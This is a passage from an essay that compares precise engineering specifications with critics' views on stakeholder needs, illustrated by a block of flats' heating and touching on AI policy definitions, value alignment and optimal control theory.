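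When the customer and the main stakeholders agree on the requirements, the document becomes a baseline, which nobody may alter without formal approval. According to NASA's handbook, this process should ensure that "any product change is beneficial and is effected without adverse consequences". The steps also overlap, and NASA's *SEH 4.0 System Design Processes* describes them as highly iterative. NASA tells design teams not to rely solely on the requirements they receive, because they might misread them and build something unwanted. Practitioners sometimes treat the process as paperwork. PPI (2026), which publishes a trade journal, published Art Villanueva's argument that many now confuse systems engineering with compliance, when it is a discipline of judgment.

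### Three requirements for a comfortable building

"The building should be comfortable" is a reasonable thing for a tenant to want and a hopeless thing to put in a contract. An engineer might replace it with the earlier requirement for living rooms and two more:

- The heating shall keep every living room at 18 °C or above from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. whenever the outdoor temperature is above −5 °C.
- The heating shall keep its noise in every bedroom at or below 30 decibels, averaged from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m.
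- The ventilation shall bring the humidity in every bathroom below 70% within an hour of a ten-minute shower.

Each number in the objective affects how powerful the boiler must be or when a tenant has a claim. Raising the indoor temperature from 18 °C to 20 °C would take another 4 kW from the boiler. Lowering the outdoor limit from −5 °C to −10 °C would take another 10 kW, which the landlord would be buying for a few nights in most winters. A tenant with a cold living room has no claim if the temperature outside falls to −6 °C, and neither does one who gets home from a late shift at midnight.

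The noise limit looks strict, because 30 decibels is about as loud as a whisper. But the average can hide a lot. Decibels are logarithmic, so each extra 10 means ten times the sound energy. Suppose that the pipes bang twenty times a night, each time for one second at 60 decibels, the level of ordinary conversation, and are otherwise silent. Eight hours contain 28,800 seconds, so the average is

10 × log₁₀(20 × 10⁶ / 28,800) ≈ 28.4 decibels.

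The heating meets the requirement, but its noise keeps the tenants awake. The heating would have failed a limit on peak noise. The requirement also sets no limit on noise during the day, when the nurse sleeps.

In the bathroom, cutting the hour to fifteen minutes would take a bigger fan, which would make more noise and draw more warm air out of the flat. The third requirement therefore makes the other two harder to meet. The test is also based on one shower, while a family of five may take theirs one after another.

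Systems engineers would say this shows the method working. Someone had to decide how often the pipes could bang each night, even if only implicitly, by choosing the pipe brackets. Now that the decision is written down, a tenant who reads the document closely can object to it.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering, lists nine qualities that each requirement should have. These qualities are easiest to understand from sentences that lack them.

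| Quality | Meaning | A sentence that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary | Deleting it would leave a real gap | The boiler shall be blue. |
| Appropriate | It suits the level of detail and leaves the designer free where possible | The flats shall have 15 mm copper pipes. |
| Unambiguous | It has only one reading | The heating shall run on cold nights. |
| Complete | The reader needs no further information | Bedrooms shall reach a temperature to be agreed. |
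| Singular | It covers one thing | The boiler shall restart after a power cut and report faults. |
| Feasible | Someone can achieve it at acceptable cost and risk | The heating shall never fail. |
| Verifiable | Someone can prove whether the system meets it | The controls shall be easy to use. |
| Correct | It accurately represents the need behind it | The hall shall stay at 20 °C. (The tenants asked for warm flats.) |
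| Conforming | It follows the agreed form of words | Radiators in the bathrooms would be nice. |

The whole set of requirements should also be complete, consistent, feasible, comprehensible and possible to validate. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* covers similar ground as a checklist and lists unverifiable words such as "safe", "adequate" and "user-friendly". It also includes a useful question for avoiding false precision: what is the worst that could happen if the tolerance doubled or tripled?

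Most of these qualities concern the sentence itself, so a careful editor could check them by reading it. But correctness has to be checked against the building, which determines whether a warm hall means warm flats.

### The world, the specification and the requirement

In "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how these things fit together. They separate three kinds of statement that engineers tend to run together in one document. A *requirement*, R, describes how people want the world to be. *Domain knowledge*, K, describes how the world is, whatever the machine does. A *specification*, S, describes how the machine should behave, and refers only to things at its boundary with the world, which it can sense or control. The engineer has done the job when K and S are consistent with each other and together imply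 R:

K, S ⊢ R.

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows logically from those on the left. (Here "specification" has a narrower meaning than the full set of requirements, since it covers only the machine.)

For the block of flats, the three statements might be

- R: every living room is at 18 °C or above.
- K: no living room is more than 2 °C colder than the hall.
- S: the controller keeps the hall at 20 °C or above.

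The controller has no thermometer in the living rooms, so S cannot refer to their temperatures. K links their temperatures to the hall's. If the hall is at 20 °C and no living room is more than two degrees colder, then every living room is at 18 °C or above.

But K is false, because the boiler room warms the hall and the top floor is four degrees colder. The logic is still valid and the controller still satisfies S, so the fault isn't in the controller's software. The engineer has to correct K to "no more than 4 °C colder" and then find a specification that works with it. Keeping the hall at 22 °C would work, though it would overheat the ground floor.

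The same kind of failure killed two people at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. The spoilers on an A320's wings and the reverse thrust of its engines help it stop after landing but could be disastrous in the air, so the designers wanted them to work only on the ground. The system allowed them to work only when there was weight on both sides of the main landing gear or, for the spoilers, when the wheels were spinning fast enough. The plane landed in a crosswind on a wet runway, and one side touched down about nine seconds before the other. Until the second side came down, the system kept the spoilers and reverse thrust off, as specified. The specification relied on a false statement about the world, that a plane that has landed will soon have its weight on both sides or its wheels spinning fast.

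Verification does not catch such an error, because it compares the machine with S. Someone has to inspect the building or the runway to find it. NASA's checklist calls for engineers to state every assumption and confirm it before the requirements become a baseline, but this works only for the assumptions they notice they are making.

### The case for writing it down

The practical argument for precise objectives is that people who never meet can work to the same text. A radiator manufacturer in another country can supply the block without knowing any of its tenants. Apollo involved hundreds of thousands of people, too many for its engineers to rely on reaching a shared understanding by talking things over.

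A precise text also lets people show that something has failed. A tenant whose lease promises 18 °C can photograph a thermometer at 16 °C, but if the lease promises only a comfortable flat, the landlord can answer a complaint about the cold by telling the tenant to wear a jumper. Being able to show a failure matters most to the weaker party, which is easy to forget when critics describe specifications as instruments of the people in charge.

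Writing the objective down also shows planners the trade-offs. Quade describes an analysis of a large extension to New York City's water system, in which analysts used a computer model to explore hundreds of configurations and calculate several measures of effectiveness for each. The planners could see how much of one measure they would lose by asking for more of another. They saved about $100 million, roughly two-thirds of what the analysts thought technically possible. Alain Enthoven, who ran systems analysis for McNamara, was more modest about what analysis could do for national policy. In a passage that Quade and Boucher quote, he says that it cannot prove any choice optimal, and that the analyst's job is to show policy-makers exactly where value judgments enter so that they can make their own.

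Documenting Zave and Jackson's three statements also helps show who is responsible for a failure, because each statement can have an owner. If the hall in the block falls to 17 °C, the firm that supplied the controller is responsible. If the hall is at 20 °C and the top floor at 16 °C, the engineer who assumed a difference of two degrees is at fault. If every living room is at 18 °C and the couple are still cold, the landlord asked for too little.

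This is a strong case, and the alternative, trusting a good contractor to understand what people want, does not work for large projects. But if a requirement is precise, contractors can build to it, inspectors can test against it and lawyers can enforce it just as well when it is the wrong requirement.

### One value function instead of many requirements

Some engineers accept the case for a precise objective but think that lists of requirements are a poor way to express one. In "Value-Driven Design", a paper first presented in 2009, Paul Collopy and Peter Hollingsworth proposed giving design teams a function to maximise instead of targets for attributes such as weight, cost and reliability. A team given targets has no reason to do better than meet them, and is not allowed to miss one slightly in exchange for a large gain elsewhere.

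Suppose the block needs 100,000 kWh of heat a year, gas costs 6p per kWh, and the landlord requires a boiler with at least 90% efficiency. A 90% boiler burns £6,667 of gas a year. One supplier has a 94% boiler for £2,000 more, which would save £284 a year, or about £4,250 over fifteen years. Another has an 89% boiler for £3,000 less, which would add £75 a year to the gas bill, or about £1,100 over fifteen years. Both are better for the landlord than the 90% boiler. Yet the requirement excludes the 89% boiler, and a landlord who takes the lowest bid that complies will never buy the 94% one.

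With a value function, the landlord would score each offer by its purchase price plus fifteen years of gas. On a large project no single team can calculate the value of the whole system, so the systems engineers work out how much that value changes with each attribute near a reference design. If V is the value of the system and x₁ to xₙ are its attributes, then for small changes

ΔV ≈ (∂V/∂x₁)Δx₁ + … + (∂V/∂xₙ)Δxₙ.

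Each derivative measures how much the objective changes when one property of a component changes. The boiler team can use it to value a point of efficiency and the pipe team to value a lost kilowatt, so each can look for worthwhile trade-offs without asking the other. The derivatives are accurate only near the reference design, so the engineers have to recalculate them as the design changes. Some fixed requirements remain, since two pipes that join must have the same diameter.

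Value-driven design relies more on a stated objective than the requirements tradition does. Optimal control does something similar for a machine in operation by deriving the controller from an objective function. A list of requirements need not specify how much gas silence at night is worth. A value function has to include that rate of exchange, and leaving silence out of the function sets the rate to zero.

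### What the OECD changed in its definition of AI

The idea that a person states the objective and a machine pursues it also entered AI policy. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI that many governments have since drawn on. It defined an AI system as a machine that takes "human-defined objectives" and serves them by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions, with effects on a physical or virtual environment. Hall would have recognised this arrangement, in which people select the objectives before the system pursues them.

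Starting from a precise statement of purpose worked well enough for a route planner, but developers of systems that learn from data often have no such statement. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed 43 studies and noted that AI systems usually lack precise requirements, partly because data determine some of what they do. Developers of language models do write down an exact objective function for training, but it doesn't state what the system is for. At first it mainly rewards the model for predicting the next piece of text, which is not why people use chatbots.

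In November 2023 the OECD dropped the words "human-defined" from its definition of an AI system. Under the new definition, an AI system works "for explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to generate outputs, which now include content. In March 2024 the OECD explained in a memorandum that an objective may be implicit in rules or in training data, and that developers may not fully know it in advance. One of its examples is a recommender system that gradually learns each user's preferences.

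The European Union made the same change. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act referred to "human-defined objectives", which the final Act of 2024 replaced with "explicit or implicit objectives". Other parts of the Act still follow the engineers' approach. The provider of a high-risk system has to state the system's intended purpose and test it against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand.

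## The critics' view: no specification captures every stakeholder's needs

### Four claims in one objection

The critics' objection to specifications combines four claims: some stakeholders are never asked what they need, people cannot put some of their needs into words, needs conflict with one another, and needs change once the system is in use. Critics often argue for one of these claims and then conclude another, but each needs its own argument.

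An engineer can consult only the people on a list, which includes only those its author already knows about. Those left out are the least likely to correct it, because they may not know it exists. In the block of flats, a lodger rents a box room on the third floor without the landlord's knowledge. The room has no radiator, but the engineer surveys only the twenty leaseholders, and the lodger would risk eviction by filling in a copy of the survey.

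People also know things about their own comfort that they can't state, and they have never faced many of the trade-offs a designer asks about. If an engineer asks the retired couple how many degrees they would give up at 7 a.m. to stop the pipes banging at 3 a.m., they may politely give a number. They can't tell whether it is right until they have lived for a week in a quieter, cooler flat.

Even if everyone answers clearly, the answers may be incompatible, and more information only makes the conflict more obvious. A valve on every radiator would let the couple have 22 °C at noon while the nurse sleeps at 16 °C. But the landlord divides the gas bill equally among the flats, so the nurse would help pay for the couple's heat. The couple think this is fair because they are old, but the nurse disagrees.

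Finally, a system changes the lives of the people who use it, so even a perfect survey done beforehand would go out of date. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, gives the example of jaywalking, a concept that did not exist until cars had changed what roads were for. In the block, once the flats are reliably warm, one tenant brings an elderly parent to live there and another gives away a paraffin heater. A heating breakdown, which used to be a nuisance, could then put someone in hospital.

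These claims call for different remedies. A longer list would help the lodger but do nothing about the gas bill. The conflicts would remain even if every stakeholder were present, articulate and unchanging.

### Choosing ends and means together

The best-known argument about needs that people cannot state in advance comes from Charles Lindblom, a political economist at Yale. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an official who has to make policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the official would list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and decide how much of each is worth giving up for the others. The official would then compare every possible policy and choose the one with the highest total value. Nobody could do this for a whole society. In practice, officials set a simple goal such as level prices, keep one or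 two others in mind, and compare a few policies close to the present one. Then they see what happens and try again. Lindblom thought this method was often better as well as easier.

Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, explained why with the example of someone buying a car. The buyer wants speed, convenience, status and some pleasure in colour and shape. The buyer decides how much each of these matters in the act of picking a car, rather than deciding first and then looking for the car that fits, as in theory. The buyer may not have cared about looks until seeing the cars, and could hardly describe the resulting balance of preferences except by pointing to the chosen car and the rejected ones.

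Choosing this way also lets people agree without sharing an objective. Legislators can support the same sales tax for different reasons. In the block, everyone might vote for the same new boiler, the landlord because it burns less gas, the couple because it is powerful and the nurse because it is quiet. They might never agree on a boiler if they had to agree on an objective function first.

The RAND economist Charles Hitch accepted part of this. In a 1957 article that Lindblom quotes, Hitch called operations research "the art of suboptimizing", by which he meant solving lower-level problems. A model could include most of what matters for traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but only an almost trivial share of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision.

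Lindblom's method simplifies decisions by deliberately leaving things out. In his example, a president plans a large highway programme for defence, traffic and economic development. The plan leaves out road deaths, the profits of toll roads, the destruction of homes and the effect on churchgoing. The toll-road authorities will object in Congress. Years later, the clergy may notice people driving on Sundays and respond without connecting this to the highways. Lindblom argued that policy as a whole can be rational even if every decision-maker neglects important values, as long as somebody else attends to them.

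Lindblom was assuming a lot when he relied on a counterforce to defend neglected interests. A family whose house is in the way of a toll road needs a defender before demolition starts, and the road authority already has lawyers. According to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, his later work rejected the idea that such a counterforce generally develops, because corporations have far more money, knowledge and access to government than anyone else. His criticism of the textbook method has lasted better, and in 2015 the political scientist Bendor judged in *Incrementalism* that it had held up well. Muddling through is a good way to deal with needs that people discover only by choosing, but it does little for people who are not consulted.

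### Problems without a final statement

Horst Rittel, who taught design at Berkeley, and his colleague Melvin Webber, a city planner, thought the trouble began even earlier, with the statement of the problem. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they called social problems "wicked", in contrast to tame ones such as a chess puzzle. Rittel had used the word before, and the American philosopher C. West Churchman took it up in a 1967 editorial. According to Wikipedia's *Wicked problem*, Churchman thought operations researchers had a moral responsibility to tell managers where their solutions had failed to tame such problems.

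Rittel and Webber listed ten characteristics of wicked problems. The most important is that they have no definitive formulation, because each way of stating the problem implies a remedy. If the top floor is cold because the boiler is too weak, the landlord should buy a bigger one. If heat escapes through the roof, the landlord should insulate it. If the couple's pension is too small to run an electric fire, the remedy lies with the government. An engineer can measure how much heat the roof loses, but no measurement will show whether the landlord or the state ought to pay.

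Wicked problems also have no stopping rule, so planners usually stop when they run out of time or money. Every attempt has consequences that planners cannot easily undo, so it is hard to learn by trial and error. Rittel and Webber disagreed with Lindblom's preference for small steps because a small improvement can make a larger one harder. For example, a bigger boiler might make the top floor just warm enough that nobody insulates the roof.

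Rittel and Webber concluded that it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions to social problems "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". The landlord's formula does give a best temperature once everyone accepts both the formula and a value for w, the weight on saving gas, but in their view a planner has no neutral way to choose w.

Calling a problem "wicked" can also become an excuse for vague planning. Most projects have tame parts, such as choosing the diameter of the pipes, and wicked parts, such as deciding who pays for the gas. Some statements of a problem are also better than others, even if none is final. "Keep the hall at 20 °C" was a bad statement of the tenants' problem, and one thermometer on the top floor would have shown this.

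### Aerospace methods for social problems

In 1965 the American senator Gaylord Nelson asked why the specialists who could put a man in space could not work out how to keep him out of jail. Governor Edmund G. Brown of California, expecting cuts in defence and aerospace jobs, had already launched an experiment in 1964 that gave aerospace companies four contracts to apply systems analysis to the state's problems.

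Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley's Space Sciences Laboratory, argued in *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems* (1968) that the word "system" had misled analysts. Because people speak of both weapons systems and welfare systems, the analysts assumed that the same tools would work on both. But a welfare system looks very different to an administrator, a recipient and a politician. The analyst has to choose one definition, and that choice determines which data and variables count. Analysts also tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure. Hoos complained that the method has no ground rules for identifying "the Peter being robbed and the Paul getting paid".

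Hoos also found that government agencies hired outside monitors to check the studies, but these monitors usually came from the same profession and recommended more studies. In most cases outsiders could not get copies of the final report. This weakens the engineers' argument that a written objective is open to challenge, since people can challenge it only if they can read it.

Hoos expanded the criticism in a 1972 book, *Systems Analysis in Public Policy*, which, according to its publisher, UC Press, draws on studies in health, education, welfare and crime. In one chapter, *Futurology and the future of systems analysis*, later reprinted on its own, Hoos argued that designs for the future reveal more about their creators' outlook than about the changes ahead. Graham Mathieson, a British defence analyst who introduced the reprint, admired the chapter but noted that its references disappear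 as the tone grows angrier. The 1968 talk has a similar weakness, because it accuses analysts of leaving out what matters but describes no study in which an omission changed the result.

Hoos proposed involving behavioural scientists and other specialists throughout. The proposal gives welfare recipients no role, so even if analysts came to understand welfare better, the people who live on it would still have no say. Some on the engineers' side agreed that the systems approach had limits. Quade (1969), in *The Systems Approach and Public Policy*, wrote that the method had succeeded in fields with limited goals and centralised authority, and needed reforms to be useful in government.

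### Where the system stops

Churchman helped write one of the first textbooks of operations research, and came to think that its practitioners drew the boundaries of their systems too casually. In *The Systems Approach* (1968) he suggested asking two questions about anything that might belong to a system's environment: can I do anything about it, and does it matter to my objectives? The environment consists of things that matter but that one cannot control. For the landlord, this includes the frost, but not the boiler, which the landlord controls and cares about and which is therefore part of the system.

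The fumes from the flue belong to neither the system nor its environment. The landlord could raise the flue, but the neighbours' coughing affects neither the comfort of the flats nor the gas bill, so the engineers leave it out of the analysis, however careful they are otherwise. This classification also depends on who is making it. For the tenants, the landlord's budget is part of the environment, just like the frost.

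Churchman wanted planners to look at a system through other people's eyes and keep widening its boundary. He also saw that this widening had no natural end, since a planner who considers the flue is led to consider the city's air and then national energy policy. In *The Systems Approach and Its Enemies* (1979), he discussed politics, morality, religion and aesthetics, which planners cannot absorb into a plan because many people refuse to treat their lives as parts of a system. He thought planners should still listen to these "enemies".

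Peter Checkland developed soft systems methodology for such situations. After a career in the chemical industry, he moved to Lancaster University and tried to apply systems engineering to managers' problems. This often failed at the start because the managers disagreed about the objective or could not say what it was. The methods Checkland called "hard" begin with a known objective and look for an efficient way to reach it, whereas soft systems methodology includes finding out what people want.

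The participants begin by drawing the situation, including any quarrels. Then they write several definitions of what the system might be for and say whose view each expresses. The landlord might describe the heating as "a system to protect the building from frost and damp at the lowest cost", and the couple as "a system that lets old people stay at home through the winter". For each definition, the participants work out what activities it would require and compare these with what actually happens. Unlike the landlord's definition, the couple's requires somebody to notice when a flat has gone cold. Even if the two sides never agree on what the heating is for, they can then agree that the caretaker should knock on doors during a frost.

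The method works only if people can speak freely, and a caretaker may hold back in front of the landlord. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss student of Churchman's, addressed this problem in *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983). He distinguished the people involved in a plan from those it only affects, and wrote twelve questions to ask about any plan, both as it is and as it ought to be. They cover whose interests the plan serves, who decides, whose expertise counts, and who speaks for those affected but not involved.

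Ulrich showed that people don't need technical knowledge to challenge a boundary. Suppose a landlord installs a new boiler, and a neighbour downwind who knows nothing about boilers objects. The landlord can call the boiler an improvement only by ignoring the harm it does beyond the property line. Expertise in boilers does not justify ignoring that harm, so the landlord is no more an expert on this question than the neighbour. The landlord can still refuse to answer the objection.

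### Standards to learn and standards to settle

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) brought these arguments to AI in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They thought AI safety and AI governance researchers lacked a common vocabulary, so they defined more than thirty terms. In their lexicon, a specification covers an agent's environment, sensors, actuators and internal model as well as its objective function. By this definition, the heating system's specification includes the thermometer's position in the hall as well as the 20 °C target.

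The critics' most important distinction is between *normative uncertainty*, in which a system has yet to learn an existing standard it should meet, and *normative indeterminacy*, in which there is no agreed standard yet and the people concerned have to settle one.

Suppose that a learning thermostat sets a single noon temperature, T, for the whole block. At first it has no data on what suits the couple and the nurse. After a winter of records from their radiator valves, its estimates settle at 22 °C and 16 °C. Now let the couple's discomfort have a weight a, between 0 and 1, and the nurse's the remaining 1 − a. The thermostat should minimise

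a(T − 22)² + (1 − a)(T − 16)²,

which is lowest at T = 16 + 6a. The records have removed the uncertainty about the 22 and the 16. They give no value for a, so the right temperature could still be anything from 16 °C to 22 °C.

One possible answer is that *a* is just another unknown fact about fairness that a good enough system could learn. Dobbe and colleagues compare this with epistemicism, a position in the philosophy of vague words. Epistemicists hold that if someone removes grains from a heap of sand one by one, there is one particular grain whose removal stops it being a heap, even if nobody knows which. Dobbe and colleagues find the same assumption in value alignment, the attempt to build systems that learn what people value. Their main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about them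 and learn them chiefly from human behaviour. They object that behaviour may be hard to observe and that observing it may mean surveillance.

Gilbert's dissertation raises the stronger objection that, even if a true function for human values exists, nobody could discover, measure or defend it without reordering people's lives to fit it. To learn how the tenants trade warmth against money, the landlord would have to meter each flat and charge for the heat. The tenants do not pay by the degree now, so the charge would change how they behave.

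Dobbe and colleagues also examine two other responses to vague standards. Some critics hold that no scheme could represent all human values, and they tend to favour rejecting a system outright, as some do with facial recognition. Researchers on algorithmic fairness instead write formal definitions of a fair outcome, but somebody still has to choose among them. Dobbe and colleagues think each response supplies a useful kind of feedback but is not enough alone.

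### Why they think AI safety is rediscovering cybernetics

According to Dobbe and colleagues, AI safety "is rediscovering cybernetics on new ground". Value alignment presupposes a precise description of what people value, even if a machine has to learn that description. In cybernetics, as they read it, people judge a system by the results of its actions and adjust it accordingly. They add that safety depends on how a model, its operators and the institutions around it interact, so studying the model alone cannot establish it.

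This is half right as a reading of Wiener, because his loops respond to results but cannot change their own goal. Dobbe and colleagues need a second loop around the first, through which the tenants' reactions can change that goal. They find a precedent in second-order cybernetics, whose practitioners applied feedback to cybernetics itself.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) notes that AI safety researchers try to align systems with the rewards people intend instead of the ones they specify, because people struggle to make their own goals explicit. These researchers and their critics agree that people cannot put all their needs into words, but disagree about whether a machine can learn the rest by observation. Safety researchers themselves have doubts about such learning. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues,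 2021) points to the field's work on corrigibility, the ability to correct a system's behaviour later, which would hardly matter if systems could learn human values perfectly.

### Hard choices, feedback channels and dissent

The "hard choices" in the title of Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz's paper come from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par if they are comparable in importance, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. A small improvement to one option tests whether they are equal. If a quiet night and a warm noon were exactly equal in value to someone, an extra half-degree at noon should tip the balance. If it doesn't, they were not equal. Chang had a single chooser in mind, and Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups. This blurs the distinction between a choice that is hard for one person and a disagreement between people, because the nurse and the couple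 may each know exactly what they want but want different things.

Dobbe and colleagues expect hard choices at four stages of development. The last column of the table applies them to the block.

| Stage | The choice | In the block of flats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sociotechnical specification: deciding what the system is for | Include more people, or resolve the matter in workable requirements | Wait to hear from the neighbours, or order the boiler before winter |
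| Featurization: deciding what the model can represent | Leave out something that matters, or represent it badly | Ignore who is at home, or infer it from movement in the hall |
| Optimization: tuning the system and testing it | Verification or validation | Spend the budget on tests in empty flats, or on visits to tenants in January |
| Integration: putting the system into use | Exit or voice | Let tenants leave the shared heating, or let them vote on its settings |

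(Dobbe and colleagues define verification partly as checking whether developers built the right system, which engineers usually call validation.)

Dobbe and colleagues want channels at each stage through which stakeholders can change the specification. Ordinary feedback may not be enough. When a tenant opens a window, for example, the controller detects a drop in temperature and burns more gas. They define dissent as deliberate feedback that differs from earlier inputs and challenges the grounds for agreement on the specification. A petition to unlock the thermostat's box would be dissent. They take the idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued that dissent restrains majorities and keeps policy experimental.

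"Exit" and "voice" are the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for leaving an organisation and complaining to it. Dobbe and colleagues want people to have both. If people are free to leave and most stay, that is some evidence that they expect to be heard. Voice matters more where leaving is difficult, as with the largest social media platforms or in a city with no empty flats. If dissent continues, developers should still be able to decide not to build the system.

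These criticisms are compatible with writing specifications. Dobbe and colleagues ask developers to negotiate requirements, assign responsibilities and make commitments to stakeholders about how the system will operate. Their proposal is weaker on what happens after somebody dissents. They describe their framework as conceptual, report no trial of it, and rely heavily on developers' solidarity and sense of stewardship. They do say that high-stakes systems need democratic oversight with "teeth", but a landlord could set up a feedback channel, such as a suggestion box, without being obliged to act on the complaints.

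### The engineers' replies

Engineers reply that they revise specifications repeatedly. This is a good answer to the claim that needs change in use, because the landlord can add a requirement for backup heating when the elderly parent moves in. Revision also helps with needs that people cannot put into words. The engineer can install a trial boiler in one stairwell and ask the tenants what they think, a method Lindblom would have approved of. Revision helps the lodger less if every new version goes to the same twenty leaseholders, and it does not settle the argument about the gas bill. Some decisions are also hard to revise, such as the size of the pipes inside the walls.

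They also point out that capturing every stakeholder's needs may be difficult without being impossible. The engineer could find out about the lodger's room by putting up a notice in the hall and letting people answer anonymously. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody asks some of the stakeholders, since such omissions often come from too little effort. The critics' own methods also miss people, since the nurse will sleep through an afternoon tenants' meeting. Careful interviews can also bring out many needs that people did not mention at first, but however careful the engineer is, the couple and the nurse will still want different things.

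The engineers' best reply is that a system built without a stated objective still embodies one, which nobody can inspect. Suppose the landlord abandons formulas, the caretaker sets the noon temperature by listening to complaints, and it ends up at 21 °C. Since T = 16 + 6a, a is 5/6, so the caretaker is in effect giving the couple's discomfort five times the weight of the nurse's, perhaps only because the couple are awake to complain. An essay in *When Values Conflict* similarly argues that explicit analysis in government lets people ask whether objectives are consistent, for example when one programme irrigates more farmland while another takes land out of cultivation. Such analysis can also give outsiders arguments against a powerful bureaucracy.

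Lindblom might answer that the caretaker never had a formula and that the analyst invented the five-to-one ratio. Even if so, the ratio gives the nurse something definite to object to. Stating the objective therefore helps with conflicting needs, because it shows who has given way, though not who should. It can also help people nobody asked, if they see the document and notice that they were left out. It does not by itself keep up with changing needs. It may make matters worse for needs that people cannot put into words, because people have no reason to keep asking once a document looks complete.

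## Whether feedback can do without an exact objective

### Wiener's squared error

Wiener explained control by feedback, but the theory behind the anti-aircraft predictor began with an exact objective function. This was the *mean squared error*, the square of the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over all the flight paths the gunners might face.

A weather forecast shows how the method works. Suppose that an engineer wants to fire up the boiler in the block of flats before a cold day arrives, and forecasts tomorrow's outdoor temperature from today's. Let x be the number of degrees by which today differs from the seasonal average, and σ² the average value of x². Suppose also that the correlation between one day's x and the next day's is 0.8. If the forecast for tomorrow is b times x, its mean squared error is

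σ²(1 − 1.6b + b²).

This is lowest at b = 0.8, where it equals 0.36σ². After a day 5 degrees colder than usual, the engineer should expect the next day to be 4 degrees colder than usual.

Wiener solved the same problem for a continuous flight path, using the whole past instead of a single reading. As MIT News explains, the difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each earlier measurement. *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory*, Wiener's 1950 paper, divides the future into a part that a weighted sum of past values can reproduce and a remainder that is uncorrelated with all of them. The weighted sum is the prediction, and the mean square of the remainder is the smallest error that any such prediction can have. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had already studied how small this error could be. Wiener wanted a way to build a device that came close to that minimum.

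In *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that people had generally thought of engineering design as an art, and that reducing it to a minimisation problem put it on "a far more scientific basis". He expected the same approach to work in many other parts of engineering.

However, squared error does not quite measure what a gunner cares about. A shell that misses by 200 metres does no less damage than one that misses by 100, but squared error counts it as four times as bad. Sometimes the choice of formula makes no difference. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, cite a 1958 proof for signals that follow the bell curve. The predictor with the smallest mean squared error is then also the best by any other measure that grows with the size of the error and ignores its direction. A designer working with such signals only needs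 to know that bigger misses are worse.

### A caretaker without a target

A feedback loop can also run without anyone asking what would be best. The hourly heating loop settles at any gain between 0 and 2, and it works without a performance score or even a set point.

Suppose the tenants complain when the flats are below 19 °C and open their windows when they are above 22 °C. Each hour the caretaker raises the heating by 2 kW if there are complaints and cuts it by 2 kW if there are open windows. Each kilowatt changes the temperature by half a degree, so flats that start at 16 °C go to 17, 18 and then 19 °C, where the complaints stop. Flats that start at 25 °C cool to 22 °C. The caretaker corrects the temperature both times without having a particular temperature in mind.

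But the flats' final temperature depends on their starting temperature. Staying at 22 °C instead of 19 °C takes another 6 kW, and the landlord pays for the gas. The landlord needs a more exact objective than the caretaker's to choose between two temperatures that nobody complains about. Feedback can therefore work without an exact objective, but optimal design needs one, because an engineer can't find the best gain until somebody says how to compare the results.

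### From predictors to controllers

Engineers soon used Wiener's approach to design feedback loops. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017) report in *Kalman on dynamics and control* that the mathematician and engineer Rudolf Kalman dated the problem of the best controller "in its modern form, to Wiener and Hall at about 1943". Hall here is Albert Hall of MIT, not Arthur Hall of Bell Laboratories. Bernhardsson and Åström's lectures, *Control System Design*, give a 1957 book by George Newton, Leonard Gould and James Kaiser as the classical reference. The methods of that time analysed signals by frequency, as Wiener's did, and were awkward to compute for systems with several inputs and outputs.

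Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, developed a different method, dynamic programming. It relies on the fact that the remaining decisions in an optimal plan must be the best ones from the present position, whatever has happened so far. In 1960 Kalman combined a similar approach with a description of the system by its *state*, the smallest set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines what the system will do. For a moving vehicle, the state includes its position and velocity.

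Computers could now work out the controller from an engineer's description of the system and the objective, and Apollo's engineers extensively used a program that did this. Bernhardsson and Åström add that the method shows the best performance any controller could achieve, so engineers can tell whether an existing one is worth improving.

### The price of adjusting the boiler

The hourly loop is simple enough to solve by hand. Let e be the number of degrees by which the flats fall short of 20 °C. Let a be the number of degrees by which the controller decides to warm them over the next hour, which takes 2a more kilowatts from the boiler. Then

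next e = e − a.

Large adjustments wear out the boiler and make the pipes bang, so the designer charges for them. Each hour costs

e² + ra²,

and the best controller has the lowest total cost over all future hours. The weight r is the price of adjustment in terms of discomfort. With r = 10, an adjustment of one degree costs as much as ten hours at one degree from the set point.

Bellman's method starts by supposing that the lowest possible total, starting from an error e, is Pe² for some number P. It has this form because doubling the error doubles every adjustment in the best plan, which multiplies every cost by four. After this hour the error will be e − a, and the best total from there will be P(e − a)². The controller should therefore choose a to minimise

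e² + ra² + P(e − a)².

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives ra = P(e − a), so

a = ke, where k = P/(P + r).

With this a, the sum above comes to e² times 1 + rP/(P + r). It must also equal Pe², since that was the lowest possible total. Therefore P = 1 + rP/(P + r), which simplifies to

P² = P + r.

This makes the gain k equal to P/P², or 1/P. Solving the quadratic gives

P = (1 + √(1 + 4r))/2.

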